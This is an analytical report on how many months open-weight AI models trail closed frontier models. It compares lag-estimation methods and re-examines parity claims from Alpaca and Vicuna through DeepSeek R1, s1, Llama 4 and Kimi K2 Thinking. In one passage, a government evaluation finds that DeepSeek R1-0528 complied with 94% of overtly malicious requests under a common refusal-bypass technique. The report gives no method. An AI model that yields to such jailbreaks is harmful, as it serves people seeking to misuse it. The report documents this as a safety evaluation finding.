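The 5% rule is a reasonable way to avoid claiming differences that may be noise, but it also shortens the estimated lag of any model whose ability is uncertain. Kimi K2.6's interval ran from 148 to 159, and a model with even fewer test results could appear to tie with almost any other model. Four months is better understood as the shortest average lag reasonably consistent with the data, and six months as the estimate from treating the scores as exact.

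The tie rule also helps explain why two of Epoch AI's figures differ. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That is twice its figure for open models over almost the same period, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open. The Chinese comparison allowed ties only within 1 point, which lengthens the lag. The open group also included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that scored level with the best closed model of mid-2024 on ECI.

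### Timing each threshold

The LessWrong study measures the gap on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined scale. It sets marks on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and records the time from when a closed model first crosses a mark to when an open model does. If the same pair of models accounts for several crossings on a benchmark, they count once. The study collected about 110 measurements and drew a smoothed trend through them.

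In 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot freely obtain. On both sets, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. This trend is more credible because two separate sets of tests show it.

Contamination and training for familiar tests would naturally explain why the lag is longer on private tests. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation for why its index, which uses many public tests, may understate the gap. But the private tests also differ in subject. All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category were private, and that category had the longest lag. Open models might trail further on unfamiliar reasoning even when the questions are public.

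Hosting could also lengthen the lag measured on private tests. Anyone can run an open model, so testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and rent the model from another company that promises not to store data. Errors in that company's set-up can lower the scores, and small errors are hard to detect even by comparing several hosts. Some private tests have also been less private for closed developers. OpenAI, for example, had access to questions from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. If this raised its scores, closed models would have reached the marks earlier than they otherwise would have, making open models look further behind.

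The timing method also has a statistical weakness. The first model to cross a mark often had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at one. Benchmarks also leave out some models, so the first open model to cross a mark may just be the first one tested. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which crossings were plausible, then overruled it in several cases to include more crossings. They published the data and the reasons, so others can check those decisions.

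### Lags from the Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a weighted average of benchmark results called the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index to calculate lags for 23 open models, each of which had outscored every earlier open model. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to score at least as high and the release of the open model. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June.

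Lags based on average benchmark scores are easy to calculate and check, but a plain average counts every percentage point equally, so it can hide a real lead on tests where scores are already close to the maximum. An item response theory (IRT) scale gives more weight to gains in that range.

The tests in the index also change between versions. Version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Five of the nine have no counterpart in version 4.1.1, and the other four are newer or harder versions of earlier tests. Lags measured on different versions of the index therefore cannot be read as a trend.

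Even the order of recent models can change between versions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 and V4 Pro 52, with GPT-5.5 at 60. V4 Pro came out four days after K2.6, so on those scores it should not have qualified as a new open leader. Yet it did qualify when yaroslavvb used version 4.1 in June, so it had overtaken K2.6 without either model changing. New versions are also a poor way to rank old models, because the tests are so hard for models from 2023 that nearly all score close to the bottom, where their order is mostly noise.

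Raschka used another Artificial Analysis product, the Progress Index, to compare models from 2024 to 2026 on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory (IRT) estimate across the company's tests. On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. R1 was 130 days (4.3 months) behind, the same gap as in the LessWrong study's example.

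### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro gets both two months and eight

The methods place V4 Pro next to quite different closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers only cyber skills, found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

| Basis for the estimate | Closest closed models | Lag of V4 Pro |
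|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own table, as CAISI read it | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index 4.1, as yaroslavvb read it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's estimate from reasoning tests | between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | up to 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

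Brand and Lambert attribute CAISI's large gap to three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly: a set of cyber challenges, a private software test called PortBench, and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Under CAISI's weighting, these three make up half the total weight of the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took. The cyber challenges and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain, so each counts for 20% of the total. PortBench shares its domain with one other test and counts for 10%.

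CAISI's formula ranks models that take the same tasks solely by the weighted share of tasks they solve, so averaging its published scores in different ways can show how the weights affect the ranking. These averages only approximate CAISI's ratings, because the full analysis drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

| Weighting | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each domain | 63% | 71% | 83% |
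| Equal weight for each benchmark | 72% | 77% | 87% |
| Equal weight, without the three disputed benchmarks | 88% | 87% | 92% |

Without the three benchmarks, V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6, which was two and a half months old. CAISI's own measurements then give a lag close to the one it derived from DeepSeek's table.

Two months is not necessarily the better estimate. Three of the six remaining benchmarks are mathematics competitions on which both models score above 90%, so they could hardly show any gap. Two of the three disputed benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are held-out tests, which are the least likely to reward memorised answers. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI's weights are not right just because it chose its tests in advance. A customer who wants help with scientific questions has little reason to give cyber challenges a fifth of the total weight.

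The cyber score is also open to objection, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the cyber tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the rest, arriving at 32%. The estimate assumes that V4 Pro would do as well on the missing tasks as their difficulty suggests. This may exaggerate the gap, but it cannot be the main cause. Even if V4 Pro's true score were 46%, the same as that of Opus 4.6, its average under CAISI's weights would rise only from 63% to 66%, compared with 71% for Opus 4.6.

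Poor hosting is an unlikely explanation too. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science test GPQA Diamond. That check would reveal a badly broken installation, though a test of short answers might miss a fault that appears only in long agent tasks.

Brand and Lambert compare open and closed models using ECI. By that measure, open models have been 3 to 7 months behind closed ones since R1. Both consider the benchmarks imperfect, but Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in practice than Lambert does.

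CAISI's tests have also changed. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI used eight benchmarks, did not include abstract reasoning as a domain, and did not report a lag in months. Only four of those eight benchmarks were among the nine it used for V4 Pro. IRT can connect the two sets through the tests and models they share, but if the gap appears to widen, part of the reason could be that CAISI added tests on which American models are especially strong.

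### Percentage gaps

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead over China at 2.7% in 2026. The figure appears to compare the ratings of the top American and top Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes.

If the American model's rating is 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. Arena ratings follow the chess formula, in which a lead of *d* points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Leaving ties aside, users would therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That advantage is modest but real, and it reflects users' preferences, which may have little to do with a model's ability to complete long or difficult tasks.

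The percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the win rates unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. On ECI, the same arithmetic would put the original GPT-4 (126) only 20% behind GPT-5.5 (158), after three years of rapid progress. On CAISI's scale, it would put V4 Pro 37% behind GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's shortfall had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. The article also mentioned rankings on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of tests. If the 6% compares test scores, the scale at least has a true zero, which makes a percentage meaningful, but the figure would shrink as models approached the maximum score. Comparing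 it with Stanford's 2.7% cannot show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

### Unreleased models and separate skills

All these methods leave out unreleased models, so closed developers may have reached a given level earlier than the release dates suggest. This hardly matters to a customer choosing between products, but it makes the public lag an underestimate for a government that wants to know when a dangerous ability first existed. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the effect on the gap between the two countries' labs is less certain.

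An open model's release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after the launch. Counting from the publication of the weights, as Raschka does, lengthens the lag by that delay. That date is right for measuring when anyone could download the model, but not for judging when Moonshot had built it.

A more basic objection is that one number cannot represent many skills. Lambert argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that Chinese developers can keep up wherever they can build or buy training tasks that resemble the popular benchmarks. He expects them to struggle more in specialised work such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are more private, though he acknowledges that there is very little evidence about those fields. He also notes that open models are far behind on some tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly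 strong on many others.

Because scores on different tests are correlated, a single scale is still a meaningful summary. It is most useful for following the whole field over several years, and less useful for decisions about a particular skill, for which separate lag estimates are available. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used outside data to put the general lag of open models at four to eight months. On UK AISI's own cyber tests, the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and fell to four to seven in 2026.

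Even within cyber security, the lag depends on the task. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 UK AISI tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long series of steps to complete an attack.

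## What became of the parity claims of 2023 to early 2025?

None of these composite scales existed in March 2023, when university teams began to claim that their cheap open models matched OpenAI's. The teams judged their models mainly by asking people, or another AI model, which of two answers was better. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, developers relied mostly on tests that had right and wrong answers and that outsiders could repeat.

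### Alpaca and Vicuna

Researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca on 13 March 2023, a day before OpenAI released GPT-4. They built it by further training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that they had generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The examples cost about $500 and the training about $100. The team announced that Alpaca "behaves similarly to OpenAI's text-davinci-003" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

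The evidence was one small comparison. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) reports that its five student authors read pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The prompts were everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. The developers of Vicuna, the next imitation model, objected that leading chatbots handled such requests so well that human judges struggled to tell them apart.

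LMSYS, a group of researchers at Berkeley and other universities, released Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, which cost about $300. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS reported that the model had "more than 90%" of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific" in a note marked with an asterisk.

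The figure came from 80 questions, on which GPT-4 marked each chatbot's answers out of 10. Vicuna's marks added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, so Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's total. This percentage is hard to interpret because GPT-4 gave even poor answers decent marks. Without the extra training, LLaMA often failed to follow instructions, yet it got 74% of Vicuna's total. Multiplying the two ratios gives plain LLaMA about 68% of ChatGPT's "quality". GPT-4's marks also depended on the rival answer, as Vicuna's total on the same questions was 638 when paired with ChatGPT and 704 when paired with a version of Alpaca. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions, which is a clearer result from the same evaluation.

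The Decoder's article *Vicuna* reported the claim fairly, under a headline that named GPT-4 as the judge. Elsewhere the claim became broader. By May 2023, according to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), many people in the technology industry believed that open models were rapidly closing the gap with proprietary ones and that the top AI companies would soon have no competitive advantage. That paper, though critical of such claims, also quoted the 90% figure without its asterisk.

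### What the imitation models learned

Gudibande and colleagues tested this belief by building imitation models from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). Their main training set was a broad mix of shared ChatGPT conversations from the website Vicuna's developers had used, a published collection of ChatGPT answers, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. They trained on different amounts of this data, up to 150 million tokens. They also made a narrow set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers by asking ChatGPT to imitate examples from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

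About 70 paid raters then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

Automatic tests gave very different results. On academic knowledge, programming and Natural Questions (where ChatGPT scored 31), the models trained on broad conversations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

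| Training added to LLaMA | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The narrow training closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. A larger starting model also helped on all three tests, but adding more conversations did not help.

The raters had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the best imitation model gave an answer laid out like ChatGPT's but completely wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. The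 researchers had also removed coding questions that the raters could not judge reliably, which hid a weakness in coding.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and that a little extra training mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT. They did not test Alpaca or Vicuna directly, but the training method for their 13-billion-parameter model was close enough to Vicuna's for the result to apply. GPT-4 did rate Vicuna's answers almost as highly as ChatGPT's, but the broader claim that Vicuna was as capable as ChatGPT was false, and Vicuna's developers had warned that it was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

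The experiment's limits became important later. The largest base model had only 13 billion parameters, and the researchers tried only simple ways of collecting examples. They expected imitation to be more useful when the base model was already strong.

### Llama 3.1 405B

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a much better base model, and presented it as competitive with the leading closed models, including GPT-4o, across a range of tasks. This was already close to a claim about overall ability, so people who repeated it could not exaggerate it much. Other developers soon treated Llama 3.1 405B as the open model to beat.

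Meta's parity claim largely stood, since two composite measures showed at most a small gap. On Epoch AI's index, which relies partly on developers' own scores, Meta's model was level with the best closed model of mid-2024. On the Progress Index, it lagged by 71 days, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May.

### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, the head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024. It was supposedly a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that HyperWrite had trained to check its own reasoning before answering. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* reports Shumer's claims that it outscored GPT-4o on every test tried and "clobbers" Meta's much larger 405B model. The next day the news site Techzine called it "the new leading open-source model", without attributing the judgement to Shumer.

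Artificial Analysis published a test of Reflection on 7 September. The model scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and "significantly lower than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B", according to Artificial Analysis, as quoted by VentureBeat. If Reflection really was based on Llama 3.1 70B, the extra training had made it worse on this test.

Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when uploading the weights, The Decoder (2024) reported. But Artificial Analysis also tested a private version through Shumer's own service and still could not reach the announced results, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. Shumer apologised on 10 September, writing "I got ahead of myself."

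About a month later, Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem and said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. VentureBeat reported that Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, pointed out that Chaudhary's own data showed different scores on at least four benchmarks. A late reproduction is convincing only if everyone can be sure it used the model originally announced, and another critic noted that Chaudhary had had enough time to train a new one.

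Reflection differs from Vicuna because even its narrow claim failed. The tests do not show whether the cause was error or deception. Open weights do make a claim easier to check, since an outside tester found the problem in only two days.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described it as comparable to leading closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a series of benchmarks. It also reported that V3 trailed both models on SimpleQA, an English test of factual knowledge, and was slightly behind Claude in software engineering.

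The scores fit that description. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, V3 got 90.2%, compared with 78.3% for Claude and 74.6% for GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified it got 42.0%, between Claude's 50.8% and GPT-4o's 38.8%. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) nevertheless replaced "comparable" with "matches or exceeds" and left out the exceptions.

Outside evidence is less favourable to V3 than DeepSeek's own tests. yaroslavvb calculated that V3 lagged by 9.8 months, which goes back to about March 2024, before either rival came out. The calculation used a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, which ranks older models poorly, so it is weak evidence that V3 was behind GPT-4o.

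The choice of rivals is a larger problem for the broad reading. By December 2024 the frontier included OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, o1 scored 79.2% and V3 scored 39.2%. V3 was roughly level with the best models that answer without long reasoning, at least on DeepSeek's tests, but well behind the frontier in mathematics.

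### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek closed most of that gap within a month with R1, released on 20 January 2025. It trained the base version of V3 on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and other fields, and rewarded the model for correct results, a method called reinforcement learning. R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning and to go back over its mistakes.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) claimed performance on a par with o1 in mathematics and a similar result on programming contests. It gave scores for both models on ten tests.

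| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
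| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (plain facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 each led on five tests. R1's leads were all under 3 points, and its lead on AIME was less than a fifth of one problem out of 30. OpenAI's model led by 8 points on code editing and by 17 on simple factual questions. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The comparison therefore mixes results from two companies' test harnesses, and small differences mean little.

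Others soon repeated the claim without mentioning the tests behind it. Later that month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *s1*, a paper about a smaller reasoning model, that R1 had "successfully replicated o1-level performance". Their own table showed R1 almost 6 points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond.

New mathematics questions were a fairer test of R1 than old ones. DeepSeek had removed training texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, but it acknowledged that paraphrased questions could get past this filter. The 2025 AIME took place after R1's release, so R1 could not have trained on it. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, o1 averaged 12.0 and V3 averaged 3.3. R1's mathematical ability was real, though it now scored slightly below o1 instead of slightly above.

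DeepSeek ran that test itself, but outsiders' results also supported R1. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with o1 and an experimental Google model after the leaderboard adjusted for the style of answers, which shows that users liked its answers in areas beyond mathematics too. The LessWrong study covered earlier found that open models were closest to the frontier around R1's release, on both public and private benchmarks.

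On the Progress Index, R1 was close to the frontier but lagged it by 130 days. That lag matches the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1, whereas DeepSeek had compared R1 with the later, full o1.

The narrow claim that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming held up well. The broader reading, that R1 equalled o1 overall, was too strong, mainly because R1 had weaker factual knowledge and was worse at editing code. DeepSeek acknowledged the weakness in software engineering, where it had used little reinforcement learning because the tests take a long time to run.

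### The $5.6 million training cost

The figure of about $5.6 million often cited as the cost of R1 comes from the V3 report, published a month before R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours it had used on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
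| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the pretraining hours, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision, which is faster, so it did not need an implausibly efficient system.

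The total covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because it is based on rental prices, it also leaves out the cost of buying a cluster, and it doesn't include salaries. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each, although the company could reuse them for other models.

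The total almost certainly also leaves out a teacher model. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on outputs from a model in the R1 series. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 hours for R1, and if training the teacher took anything like that, the 5,000 hours listed for post-training could not have included it.

Those 147,000 hours cost $294,000 at the same rental price. Adding that to V3's total gives about $5.9 million for the final training of both models. R1's figure also omits some costs, including those of preparatory experiments with a smaller model on different chips.

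Others often repeated the number without the exclusions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* gave about $5.5 million as the cost of training V3 without mentioning them. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compared $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for GPT-4o, which makes DeepSeek look nearly 20 times cheaper. OpenAI has not published a breakdown like DeepSeek's, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two figures cover the same expenses.

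DeepSeek's figure is credible as the price of one training run, but it does not show what a new competitor would have to spend to develop a similar model. People arguing over chip exports soon used it as if it did.

### R1's small distilled models

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on mathematics tests. The table compares it with OpenAI's models and with Muennighoff and colleagues' s1-32B. The o1 scores are those OpenAI published in September 2024, which differ slightly from those of the December version that DeepSeek used.

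| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| R1's 1.5-billion-parameter version | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| s1-32B | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

DeepSeek broadened this claim in its own paper. It first wrote that the small model surpassed "non-reasoning baselines", meaning GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the next sentence it called these two "the best closed-source models", although o1 scored far higher than the small model on the same tests.

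The small model's lead over GPT-4o on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 is more than three times the standard error, too large to be luck. But DeepSeek's other results rule out a broader claim of parity. The model scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would earn 25%. In programming, it scored 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, about half of GPT-4o's 32.9%, but earned a higher Codeforces rating, 954 against 759.

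The training data explain much of this pattern. DeepSeek trained the small model on about 800,000 examples, nearly all generated with R1 or V3. About 49% were mathematics problems and only 1% were science questions. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The small model therefore got its starting skills from Alibaba's model and its long reasoning from R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters.

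Imitation clearly worked for DeepSeek, which is compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that broad imitation added almost no ability. DeepSeek started from models that were already good at mathematics, and its examples showed the full working instead of just a polished answer. It also concentrated on the skills that the tests measured, much as the narrow training for Natural Questions had in 2023.

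Another of DeepSeek's experiments shows how much the teacher contributed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and no examples from R1, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained on R1's outputs reached 72.6%. Reinforcement learning could still help small models that already had a grounding in mathematics. One with 7 billion parameters reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. But copying a strong teacher took less compute and worked better. This matters for rules based on training compute, because the small model's own training is only a small part of the effort behind its abilities.

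### s1

Muennighoff and colleagues tried to find the simplest way to train a reasoning model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They reported that the resulting model, s1-32B, exceeded o1-preview on competition mathematics "by up to 27%".

The 27% is a relative figure. On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 56.7% and o1-preview 44.6%, a difference of 12 points, or fewer than four problems out of 30. On MATH-500 the lead was 7.5 points. The paper's introduction broadened the claim to outperforming closed models like o1-preview. But s1-32B was nearly 14 points behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, and it trailed the full o1 on all three tests.

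Most of s1's ability came from the Qwen model it was built on, which already scored 84.0% on MATH-500 and 26.7% on AIME 2024 before the extra training. Gemini, whose worked solutions were used to train s1, scored 60.0% on AIME, slightly more than s1. Only about 54% of those solutions were correct, so s1 probably learned a way of working more than a set of answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that their examples merely activated this ability.

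The training used about 7 chip-hours, or $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed. As with V3, this figure leaves out most of the work. The researchers had Gemini answer 59,000 questions, then used other models to select the most difficult and varied ones. A model trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random scored 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the model trained on the selected examples.

They raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7% by controlling how long the model worked on each question. Whenever it was about to stop, they added the word "Wait", which often made it check its answer. They could also cut the reasoning short. Varying the length produced a curve of rising scores like the one OpenAI had published for o1, and they called it the first reproduction of OpenAI's result.

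*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of s1's scaling curve came from cutting the reasoning short. A low length limit reduces the score, and raising the limit brings it back towards what the model would have scored without one. Models like o1 and R1 instead learn through reinforcement learning to reason for longer, which takes them beyond their earlier best. Adding "Wait" had helped s1 solve only two more of the 30 AIME problems, which could easily be chance. Wu's criticism doesn't dispute s1's mathematics scores, but it undermines the claim that s1 reproduced the way o1 improves.

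## How did the open flagships of 2025 and 2026 fare in independent tests?

The strongest claims for R1 and s1 concerned mathematics and programming contests. Developers of later open models also claimed that their models were near the frontier in software engineering, research and office work. Starting in September 2025, CAISI tested several of these models on the same tasks as leading American ones. It found them close to the frontier in mathematics and science, but much further behind in software engineering and cyber skills.

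### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks and reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place. But Meta acknowledged there that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". It had tuned this version for conversation and did not release it.

People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it wrote differently from the version on the leaderboard, whose answers were long and full of emojis. Chatbot Arena's operators then added the released model, which ranked 32nd. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental leaderboard version to suit human preferences.

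Unlike Reflection's announced scores, Llama 4's rating was real, since independent voters had produced it, but it was for a different version from the one people could download. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions, which suggests that Meta tested many to find one that suited the voters so well. The fall to 32nd place reveals little about Maverick's ability at programming or mathematics, but Meta's comparison in those areas was also easy, because GPT-4o was almost a year old and OpenAI had since released stronger reasoning models.

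### DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1

In May 2025 DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, and said its overall performance was approaching that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August it released V3.1, which it said was about as good as R1-0528 but faster.

CAISI compared these two models and the original R1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models did not include o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so CAISI did not test DeepSeek's claim directly. The best American model outscored V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. CAISI found the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1.

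CAISI published the scores below in December 2025, when it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model called gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | V3.1 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
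| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, said the September evaluation was clear evidence that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This fairly describes the cyber results but is too strong for the rest. V3.1 came within about a point of the best score on MMLU-Pro. It also beat Opus 4, which Anthropic had released three months earlier, on GPQA and both mathematics tests. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the downloadable American model, on six of the eight tests.

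The same announcement listed security among DeepSeek's shortcomings. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That is a serious weakness in safety training, but a model that is easy to misuse can still be very capable.

CAISI's scores for the original R1 show how much the choice of harness can affect a result. DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 25.4%. DeepSeek had used a harness called Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. CAISI had the model work as an agent, using tools and choosing its own next step, which R1 had little training to do. On GPQA, which requires no tools, CAISI's score of 72.6% was slightly above DeepSeek's own figure. DeepSeek was behind in agent work in 2025 but improving quickly.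 V3.1, released only seven months after R1, scored more than twice as high on CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025 and reported that it beat GPT-5 on two tests that allow tool use. K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 41.7% for GPT-5. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, it scored 60.2% against 54.9%. CAISI ran neither test, so its evaluation does not show whether those claims are true.

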